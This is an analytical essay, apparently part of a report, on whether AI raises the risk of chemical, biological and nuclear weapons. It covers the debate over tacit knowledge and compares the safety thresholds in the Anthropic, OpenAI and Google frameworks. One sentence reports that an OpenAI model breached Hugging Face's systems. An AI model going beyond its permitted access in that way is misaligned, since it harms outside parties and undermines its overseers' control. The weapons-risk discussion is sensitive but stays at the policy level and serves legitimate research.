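A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, the kind of uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Producing it takes large, expensive industrial plants that are hard to hide, and governments and international inspectors track existing material. Bostrom's "easy nukes" story imagines a world without this obstacle.

Expertise still matters when the material is controlled, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two weapons each require both material and expertise. Half of those who try to make the first weapon can get the material, but only one in 10,000 can get it for the second. An AI model then raises the share who have the expertise from one in 100 to one in 10.

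| | Success without the model | Success with the model | Extra successes per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Material easy to get** | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 | 45,000 |
| **Material tightly controlled** | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 |

The model makes success ten times more likely in both cases, but the danger differs enormously between them. Expertise would matter much more if control of the material weakened, or if the user were a state that already had some.

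OpenAI treats nuclear weapons separately partly because of physical obstacles, such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment, and partly because much of the necessary expertise is classified. The company argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so it continues to research the threat and to consult national security officials about how to assess it. The *Preparedness Framework* proposes to study nuclear dangers that include a model speeding up a weapons effort "while remaining undetected". Detection is central to nuclear control because a programme that inspectors discover early can be stopped.

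Secrecy about nuclear weapons limits what a model can learn from public text, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking how much the model has pieced together, and it may prevent governments from publishing the results of their own tests. The lack of published evidence about AI and nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence of safety. The case for ranking nuclear weapons lower rests mainly on the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, which is a strong reason when the attacker is an individual or a small group.

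Radiological weapons are usually listed with nuclear ones, but they spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so they need neither fissile material nor a working nuclear bomb design. The hard part is getting the radioactive material, which governments also control. Specialists generally expect such an attack to cause fear, contamination and expensive cleanup more than mass death, so radiological weapons have a weaker claim to be counted as mass-casualty weapons. OpenAI's published reasons for holding back on both types are nearly all about building a nuclear bomb. For radiological weapons, little has been published to explain either the danger from AI or the reasons for discounting it.

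### Drones and weapons not yet invented

The CBRN list dates from before modern AI, and the next weapon able to kill large numbers of people may not belong on it. One candidate is autonomous armed drones, which already exist in part. Small drones are cheap, and software that can steer them and choose targets would let a few people do what once took many trained operators. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei raises the prospect of enormous swarms of armed drones, mainly as a way for a state to defeat other armies or control its own population.

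Drones are "kinetic" weapons, which do harm by physical force such as impact or explosion. AI would be a component of the drone, whereas in the biological case it advises the person who makes the weapon. A chatbot's refusal does little to stop software already running on a drone. The harm also grows with the number of drones, so killing thousands of people would probably take a large stock of them, which states and well-funded armed groups are more likely to have than a lone attacker. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI do not give drones or other kinetic weapons their own risk category.

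Weapons that nobody has thought of are even harder to cover in a policy. They cannot qualify under OpenAI's and Meta's criteria, because a company cannot work out how a harm could happen if it has not imagined that harm. Anthropic addresses this by naming fields of research instead of weapons. One of its thresholds covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, excellent research teams in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

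The argument for this threshold is about the speed of science as a whole. Suppose a decade of research at the present pace has a 1% chance of drawing a black ball from Bostrom's urn. If AI packed a hundred years of research into the next ten, the chance for those ten years would be nearly 10%. Each discovery would be no more dangerous than before, but people would have a tenth of the time to notice a danger, agree on rules and build defences. AI would speed up defensive research as well, but negotiating treaties and building vaccine factories may not speed up as much.

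Much depends on whether weapons research would go that fast. New weapons need prototypes, physical tests and manufacturing, which take time even if an AI does the thinking quickly. The delay might be short for a weapon made mostly of software and long for one that requires a new industry. Past experience is little help because no field has yet had all of its research automated.

Anthropic does not currently test for automated weapons research. Its evaluations under this threshold cover only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and better suited to models' strengths. It also says that faster AI research could by itself bring on all the other threats in its policy very quickly. AI research is therefore a reasonable place to look for an early warning, but a model might speed up some branch of weapons science without speeding up AI research, and the evaluations do not test for that.

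## Has lack of knowledge been what held attackers back?

Developers put biological weapons first largely because they believe that attackers are short of expertise. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, is one of the firmest sceptics about AI, but she agrees with them on this point. She has long argued that knowledge is a bigger barrier to a biological weapon than materials or equipment. In an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), she added that AI does not remove this barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve.

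The dispute is largely about what "knowledge" means. A good model supplies what would-be attackers have lacked if that was mostly facts, plans and someone to answer their questions, but it changes little if they mostly lacked hands-on skill, a team that works well together and several years in which to learn. Other sceptics put more weight on equipment, or on how few people want to attempt such an attack.

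### What 400 pages left out

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley bases much of her case on interviews with people who worked in the US and Soviet programmes. Her best example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed it, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had to produce it. The plant received a sample and about 400 pages of documentation, as she told the podcast Hear This Idea in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Its staff tried for two years and failed. The designers then came to work beside them, and they succeeded after three more years. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she notes that even then the product differed from the original, because the staff had to adapt the process to their own site.

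The staff at Stepnogorsk were professionals with state funding, a detailed written account and a sample of what they were trying to make. They still did not succeed quickly, which suggests that documents were not enough. Another Soviet institute recruited leading virologists and had experienced weapons scientists train them, but its staff still needed about five years to learn the work. Former US weapons scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

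She attributes these delays to the need for tacit knowledge. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team that has worked together on one project, and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Some lies in an organisation's habits. Newcomers pick up tacit knowledge by working alongside people who have it, usually for months.

Sandbrink uses "communal" for knowledge that is spread across several specialities, and thought a model might supply it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the same word for knowledge that a particular team creates by working together. No model could have learned that from text if nobody outside the team recorded it. Both kinds probably exist, and the two researchers' disagreement about AI depends partly on which kind attackers lack.

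It can be hard to tell skill that takes practice from knowledge that nobody has written down, as a case from physics shows. Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire quality so high that Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the physicists visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method, which included greasing a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tells this story to show that scientists need a demonstration before they will persist with something difficult, and the British team did need about a year of practice to match the results. But once someone had noticed that skin oil worked better, anyone could have written it down in a sentence, and a model could have passed it on.

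### Organisation, secrecy and loyalty

The argument in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) is as much about management as about skill. People in a weapons programme have to share what they learn, but a secret programme has to keep them apart so that no one person can reveal all of it. Its leaders also tend to promote people they trust over people who know the subject. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of the book, discusses its five cases.

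| Programme | People and time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Scientists from leading universities, over almost three decades | Full research and production capacity, but no weapon that suited the armed forces |
| Soviet Union | A huge state programme with a strong scientific tradition, over several decades | Agents by the ton, but less than the programme set out to achieve |
| Iraq | Competent scientists at first, whom the regime replaced with party loyalists | Failure, in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's judgement |
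| South Africa | Managers chosen for loyalty, including a dentist who ran one facility | Failure in her judgement, though it supplied weapons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | Almost no relevant biological expertise | Failure |

Aum Shinrikyo is the closest case to the attackers AI companies worry about. The group had money, followers and a strong desire to kill. Its biological weapons work failed, and it lost some of the skill it had built up when it moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to escape attention. In 1995 it did kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon, but it had trained chemists for that work. The comparison is imperfect because living organisms are harder to work with than chemicals, but it suggests that a lack of expertise was at least part of what held the biological work back.

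The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill, fit the sceptics' account less well. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had years of hands-on experience and a specialised workplace, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge. He would also have worked alone, which suggests that not every attack requires a large, well-run organisation.

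Jacques Hymans, a political scientist and one of the reviewers, admired the book but raised the related objection that it never says what counts as success. An army wants a weapon that hits a chosen target, works predictably and spares its own troops. Someone who only wants many people to die doesn't need most of that, so the long struggles of state programmes may make the task look harder than it would be for a terrorist. Hymans points to an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility in 1979, which might have killed tens of thousands of people in different weather, even though the Soviets, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reckoning, did not yet have the finished weapon. This is a serious gap in the historical argument, but Hymans did not conclude that lone attackers are a threat, and he called a terrorist making such a weapon in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy".

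Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks that the belief that biological weapons are easy to make is itself harmful. Al-Qaeda's then deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group became interested in them because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. The former weapons scientists she interviewed often said at first that the weapons were simple to make. When she asked them to go through the whole process, they kept adding people and skills that a terrorist would need, and one eventually conceded that it was not so simple.

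She therefore advises governments to make it harder for a programme to gather expertise and fit its parts together, for instance through export controls and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons. Inspections can help even if they find nothing, because the people running a secret programme may stop work, move equipment or destroy records if they fear a visit.

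### Information as one link in a chain

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) examined whether published studies supported the two main fears about AI: that language models give attackers information and plans, and that biological design tools help them create something new. The team included researchers from universities and from Cohere and Mistral, which develop language models. They found the research immature and often speculative, and concluded that it did not show an immediate risk of either kind.

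One review examined four studies of what people could plan with a language model. The earliest, in which small groups of students used chatbots, raised concern but did not compare chatbots with the internet. The think tank RAND ran a study with 45 participants and OpenAI ran one with 100. Both made that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish enough detail for others to judge the result. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies.

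Peppin and colleagues add that information is typically an early link in the "biorisk chain", which runs from a malicious intention to the release of a working agent. Even if a model made information easy to get, an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and the skill to use it. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They therefore ask researchers to study the whole chain and to test how better information affects the later links. They believed nobody had run such tests.

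Peppin and colleagues' review of the studies is now more dated than their reasoning. The studies tested models from the GPT-4 generation, and a small study can fail to detect a real benefit. In 2024 OpenAI said that its o1 models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the models could not replace hands-on laboratory skill. By September 2026 it was treating GPT-6 Astra, as a precaution, as able to give novices real help. Peppin and colleagues had allowed for such a change, describing biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and saying that it would be irresponsible to dismiss it. They also doubted design tools because the tools were unreliable and data was scarce. The case for those doubts is somewhat weaker now that general models can run such tools and get working designs for medicines.

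The chain argument still holds, but how much AI helps an attacker depends on how many stages it makes easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has six stages and an attacker has a one-in-four chance of getting through each, so the chance of completing all six is 1 in 4,096. A model that raises the chance at a single stage to one in two improves the overall chance only to 1 in 2,048. If it does the same at every stage, the overall chance rises to 1 in 64, which is 64 times the original. If AI helps only with early reading and planning, the sceptics are right to be calm. If it also helps people manage a project, solve problems as they arise and learn new techniques, a study of any one stage will understate its effect.

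Peppin and colleagues use the figure of 30,000 people to show how high the barriers are, but someone worried about access could see it as a small number that AI might multiply.

### Can a model teach what a manual leaves out?

Brent and McKelvey give the most direct reply to the sceptics in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025). They argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because people can put most of what makes a technical project succeed into words. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemistry to build a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a demanding virus laboratory task, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user.

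The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined person can get further than experts expect. But it involved explosives, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living material is much less predictable. The conversations with the models show only what the models can explain.

Unlike a manual, a model can also keep answering follow-up questions. The staff at Stepnogorsk had 400 pages and, for two years, nobody to ask. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models can now also help with laboratory problems in real time through video and audio, so users no longer have to describe the problem in words. Some evidence from outside biology suggests that models can recover skills that experts cannot explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using language models to infer unspoken knowledge from experts' decisions and pass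 it on to novices. This requires a record of what the experts did, which may not exist for secret work or for hand movements.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that laboratory instructions written by AI can contain serious errors that a beginner would not know enough to spot. Even correct instructions have to be adapted to local conditions, and they do not give a beginner the skill to carry them out. When the podcast's host suggested a machine that could look at a dish of cells and say whether they were healthy, she doubted that a machine could capture that kind of judgement. She would worry more about a technology that made living agents behave predictably. Her point about errors was stronger when models made more of them. Researchers can test her prediction about machine judgement, which looks less certain now that models accept images and video.

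Part of the disagreement comes from the tests themselves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with questions meant to be obscure to anyone who does not work in the field or has not tried the procedure. All the models tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to defining tacit knowledge as tips that people can put into words, which is the only kind of knowledge a multiple-choice question can test. Yet not knowing these unwritten tips may be much of what stops a beginner. Nobody has measured how much, so it is unclear how worrying a high score on such a test is.

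Philosophers and sociologists disagree about whether a machine can have tacit knowledge. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Budding argued in 2025 that language models can acquire it in one technical sense, while Collins and Thorne argued in 2026 that models cannot acquire the knowledge that small groups of experts build up by talking to one another. This disagreement matters less for preventing attacks than it seems to, because a model does not need to have a skill to help a person learn it, just as a coach can help an athlete learn a routine that the coach cannot perform.

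Automation might make some of the skill unnecessary. The Federation of American Scientists describes laboratories where software designs the experiments and robots carry them out, sometimes for customers who never visit. If these become common and capable enough, a person could get results without learning to do the work by hand. Peppin and colleagues knew of no public experiments on this danger in 2024. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is doubtful too. One of her former students studied a common laboratory machine and found that it automated only one step and that people were still needed to solve the problems it created. General-purpose robots may do better, but someone will have to show that they work outside the well-run laboratories that can afford them.

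### How much the past can tell us

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that since the 1980s people have predicted that each new technology in biology would put biological weapons within anyone's reach. Synthetic DNA and the gene-editing method CRISPR both prompted such warnings, but the attacks did not follow. That record is a good reason to distrust the next confident prediction, but it does not establish that the next technology will be harmless, particularly because the earlier ones were tools for specialists, while non-specialists can use language models to get explanations.

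The list of serious attempts is also too short to support much confidence. If ten groups had tried and all had failed, each attempt could still have had up to a 26% chance of success, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about one time in 20. All of those attempts would also have taken place before capable AI existed. In Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism*, McKelvey, the RAND president Jason Matheny and a co-author accept that some groups still face barriers such as getting access to a laboratory, but say that "those barriers are falling apart".

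Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, complain that this style of argument can justify almost any fear. Both have spent many years in US government work on these weapons. They say imagined AI attacks are drawing attention away from real events, including Russia's use of a chemical agent in Ukraine, and they want policy to start from data on what attackers have done. They suggest that AI companies could help pay for one of the main databases on non-state groups, which the US government stopped funding in 2024.

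Motive could also explain much of the record. Philip Egert, another of the book's reviewers, points out that a terrorist group has to choose between a biological project that may never work and a conventional attack it can carry out on a chosen day. If most groups have never seriously tried, the small number of attacks is weak evidence of how hard the work is. AI might also lead more groups to try by making success look more likely.

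### What would settle it

The clearest test is to give beginners real laboratory work, some with a model and some with only the internet. Large gains for the model group would be strong evidence against the sceptics, especially if they appeared across several kinds of task. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, proposes a warning sign: a model enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete demanding virus work. If models' scores on written tests kept rising while their users did no better in the laboratory, that would support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view.

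Such trials last weeks or months and usually involve individuals, so they would miss most of what she says about teams and organisations. Drug companies could provide some of the missing evidence, because they often move a manufacturing process from one site to another, the lawful equivalent of the transfer that went wrong at Stepnogorsk. Her account of communal knowledge would be in doubt if the receiving sites could manage with documents and an AI model instead of months of visits from the original team, and much stronger if the visits remained as long and as necessary as before. She has called for this sort of evidence, gathered by watching what scientists can and cannot do with AI in their daily work.

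Real plots would also be informative if investigators recorded how far the plotters got and what stopped them. A group that had good advice from a model but still failed in the laboratory, or fell apart through secrecy and mistrust, would support the sceptics. An untrained person who got much further than Aum Shinrikyo did, with instruction only from a model, would be strong evidence for the other side. A few more years without an attack would be little evidence either way, because both sides expect attacks to be rare.

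## Where have developers and lawmakers drawn the line?

AI developers had to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards without waiting for that evidence. In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed that developers write down in advance when they would strengthen safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each set two thresholds that cover chemical and biological weapons. The quotations below come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 of April 2025, and Google's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 of April 2026. Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on particular models.

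| Level | Whom the model helps | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | A weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" the team lacks |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them create a known threat |
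| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | "A highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the whole process "without human intervention" |
| Google, Tracked Capability Level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm" |
| Google, Critical Capability Level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

OpenAI plans to rewrite its safety framework and may change the two levels in it. Most of the current version dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the company's models are approaching or reaching the Critical levels.

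### Whom the model helps, and compared with what

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the beginner in similar terms. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate STEM degree. OpenAI's novice is anyone with a basic technical background relevant to the task, so a civil engineer would count for Anthropic but perhaps not for OpenAI. Google describes the attacker's resources but not their education, so a model that was useful only to a gifted virologist working alone with few resources might still reach Google's levels.

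None of the three policies specifies how many of these people the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, argues that the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a study found that 3% of novices succeeded with a model's help and almost none without it, nobody could tell from OpenAI's wording alone whether the model had reached High.

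The policies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives no baseline for known weapons, but for novel ones a footnote suggests a world in which the best available AI models are those of 2023.

These baseline dates affect how much a new model appears to add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of teams can finish a hard design task with the tools of 2021, 15% with the best models of 2023, and 25% with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 10 over the 2023 models. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons includes whatever GPT-4 could already do in 2023, so those capabilities do not count towards that threshold.

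A baseline fixed in the past has a big advantage because it adds up the small increases from successive models. Google's baseline is less fixed, because search engines, laboratory equipment and other software without generative AI keep improving. It is also getting harder to reproduce in an experiment, because ordinary search engines now return answers written by AI.

### How much harm, and how likely

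Anthropic's threshold for known weapons requires "catastrophic" damage, but Anthropic gives no number. It uses the word in its plain sense, to mean the most severe harms, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Taken literally, this is a very high threshold for known weapons. Anthropic's COVID-19 standard for novel weapons is more specific.

OpenAI's general definition of severe harm requires thousands of victims or vast economic damage, but its High level contains no figure. OpenAI describes the risk at that level as terrorists using known biological or chemical weapons more often, without specifying how large each attack would be.

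Google's two levels cover the same attackers and use the same baseline. They differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and the framework defines neither word. In the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI welcomes the lower level because it brings in some risk management earlier, but asks Google to explain the difference. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot check which level a model has reached.

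OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe something a model can help a person do, while Google's Critical level describes "expected harm", which normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. To estimate that, an evaluator needs to know what the model can do, how many people would try to misuse it, how often they would succeed, and how well society would cope. For example, a new vaccine could lower the expected harm from a model even if the model stayed the same.

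The phrase is ambiguous as well. Suppose that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The added expected harm is

*10,000 × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) = 0.9 deaths a year.*

If "severe scale" describes the average, 0.9 deaths a year is far below it, but if it describes the attack that has become more likely, the model has plainly reached the threshold. Google elsewhere defines its Critical levels as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm, which fits the second reading better. That reading would make Google's level closer to OpenAI's and Anthropic's than it first appears.

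Other developers have set different thresholds. Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, reserved its top level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matched existing tools would not reach it. Amazon's framework, published the same month, set its threshold at a model that would let a non-expert reliably produce and use a CBRN weapon. The word "reliably" suggests a success rate, but xAI's August 2025 policy was unusual in setting a number. xAI would accept a model for release if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This tests the model's safeguards, so a very capable model could pass by refusing to answer.

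### One model and six thresholds

A hypothetical example shows how much these differences matter. A model helps a chemistry graduate make a known chemical weapon that could kill several hundred people, which the graduate could not have done with 2021 tools. The model is of little use to professional teams and can do nothing without a person.

| Level | Has the model reached it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
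| OpenAI, High | Yes, on the wording | A novice can now create a known chemical threat |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Probably not | Several hundred deaths may fall short of "catastrophic" |
| Google, Tracked | Probably | The harm is significant, and the attacker has few resources |
| Google, Critical | Unclear | Google does not say where severe harm begins |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | No | The weapon is already known |
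| OpenAI, Critical | No | The model gives experts nothing new and cannot work alone |

OpenAI could dispute the first verdict because its general definition of severe harm starts at thousands of victims. Its tests might also fail to flag the model at all, because they focus on biology.

Now suppose instead that the model can take the place of a world-class specialist on a well-funded team, but its explanations are so technical that nobody without a doctorate can follow them. It would reach Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons but not the one for known weapons. It might well reach OpenAI's Critical level without being much help to a novice. In each of these policies, a model can reach the higher level before the lower one. Anthropic made a similar point in 2025, when it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It explained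 that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's policy has the longest revision history of the three. The first version, from September 2023, used AI Safety Levels, which the company modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level described a class of models and a specific list of controls. Anthropic also committed not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards.

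The second version, in October 2024, separated the two ideas. As Anthropic described it, a capability threshold now determined when the company should strengthen its protection, and a set of required safeguards defined the standard to apply. The safety levels remained as names for groups of safeguards. The weapons threshold then covered all four CBRN classes, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of the changes. The thresholds in the current policy cover only chemical and biological weapons.

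The 2024 revision also loosened the rules for testing. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months and to keep a sixfold safety margin, so that a model trained with up to six times as much effective computing power would not cross a threshold unnoticed. The new version allowed six months between tests and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that it had recently missed the three-month deadline by three days, and that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the margin. It argued that the short deadline led to rushed work and that the science of testing could not support a precise number. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the two rules shortly after failing to meet them in full.

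In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. In May it narrowed the security standard for models that had reached the next threshold down, so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that a widely shared trick for bypassing them was more likely to lead to this than a theft by one of a few employees. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard.

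Anthropic made the most important change in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. Until then, it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

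Anthropic calls the reason a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe as a result. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is strongest when the careful developer is only slightly ahead or behind. A company with a long lead could pause for a while without losing its influence, and Anthropic makes a separate promise for that case.

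The same revision stopped attaching a fixed list of controls to each future level. A developer should instead make a "strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. This lets the safeguards change as attackers and models do. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that people may disagree about which arguments are strong. The company would prefer third parties to decide, most likely under government regulation.

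In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3. Under the February text, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. A model now meets it if it can stand in for one of a small number of leading specialists. Anthropic said it made the change to match the threshold more closely to the threat it is concerned about.

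The rewrite made the threshold easier to reach by including weapons comparable to COVID-19, not only far worse ones. It also made the threshold harder to reach, because the model must now replace the specialist rather than just give significant help. A model that doubled an expert team's speed but left the team just as dependent on the specialist might have crossed the February threshold, but it would not cross the present one.

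### Do the lines move when models get close?

Critics of voluntary policies say that companies revise their thresholds when a model is about to reach them, and the dates give this some support. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first having to meet it, and OpenAI announced its policy rewrite the same month it found that a model might have reached a Critical level.

The timing of a revision alone cannot show bad faith, though. Companies learn most about a threshold when they try to apply it to a real model, so an honest developer would also make many of its revisions then. It is more useful to check whether a model allowed under the new wording would have been stopped under the old. Anthropic makes this fairly easy because it keeps old versions online and publishes marked-up copies of most revisions.

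On that test, the record is mixed. The narrower security standard of 2025 and the end of the unilateral commitment in 2026 both reduced what Anthropic had to do. Google has moved in the other direction. Google DeepMind (2025) refined its Critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest handling, and in April 2026 the company added Tracked levels beneath them. It also raised the security it recommends for models that reach a Critical level for misuse. The rewritten threshold for novel weapons is harder to classify.

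On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which the company had set years earlier. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. In April 2025, the company had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached it before the update. The framework prescribes the same response when a model reaches the Critical threshold for biology.

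### What a threshold triggers

At the High level for biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires strong security for the model and strong safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the most drastic trigger in the three policies, but OpenAI writes the standard itself and so decides when the halt can end.

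The company's handling of Astra shows how the clause works in practice. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the framework as a commitment to pause development at this level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial pause. The company stopped one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Many tasks involving Astra also stayed paused until they could meet stricter security rules, but some training and testing that already met the rules continued. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to a separate incident, in which another of its models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The threshold evidently disrupted development substantially, but it did not bring about the complete halt that a reader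 of the framework might have expected.

Google can continue developing a model that reaches its Critical level for CBRN weapons. Before releasing the model to the public, Google must produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it. Google also recommends a level of security meant to withstand insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. If a model at a Critical level poses a serious risk to public safety that Google has not dealt with, the company "aims" to tell the appropriate government authorities. The Tracked level triggers a similar but lighter process, without a safety case.

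Google also sets alert thresholds slightly before each Critical level, to give warning that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. A Tracked level, by contrast, marks a danger that Google considers worth managing in its own right.

At its threshold for known weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025. These include filters on what users ask and what the model writes, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards. At the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend equally strong protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response.

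Anthropic's recommendations to the industry at that point are considerably stricter. It says that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get past a model's safeguards or steal it, which would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels. That level is meant to stop most operations by the world's most capable state hackers. Anthropic does not promise to reach it by itself, so when the company announces that a model has crossed the threshold for novel weapons, this does not necessarily mean that the recommended safeguards are in place.

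### When a rival is less careful

All three policies allow a company to consider what its competitors are doing. The justification is marginal risk, but the companies attach very different conditions.

OpenAI can lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

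Google's conditions are looser. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, Google can consider whether another public model has the same capability and weaker safeguards. It can also accept less security than it recommends if that matches other developers' security for similar models, or if the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. The framework does not require Google to announce when it relies on any of these clauses. Google justifies the flexibility by saying that some protections do little good for society unless every relevant company adopts them.

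Whether developers may match a rival's weaker safeguards or must stay more protective could matter a great deal over time. Suppose nine developers have strong safeguards and a tenth has weak ones. If each may match the weakest, all ten can end up at that level. If each must stay more protective than the weakest, the nine can relax only part of the way. Neither rule constrains the tenth developer. The second rule requires the least when the rival's model is open-weight, because a company can do very little and still be more protective.

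Anthropic lists three situations in which its competitors' progress or safety measures would lead it to take further precautions. If it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development and release until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models had strong safety measures, it would delay until it could match or exceed them. If one competitor adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it would make a significant effort to catch up, but would not necessarily delay.

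The first two promises apply only to models that Anthropic counts as "highly capable", which must cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model could cross both weapons thresholds without triggering either promise to delay. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

Anthropic also has a procedure for when its argument for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing. It must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the decision. This makes it harder for the company to quietly use competition as an excuse, but nobody outside it can veto the decision.

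### The legal lines

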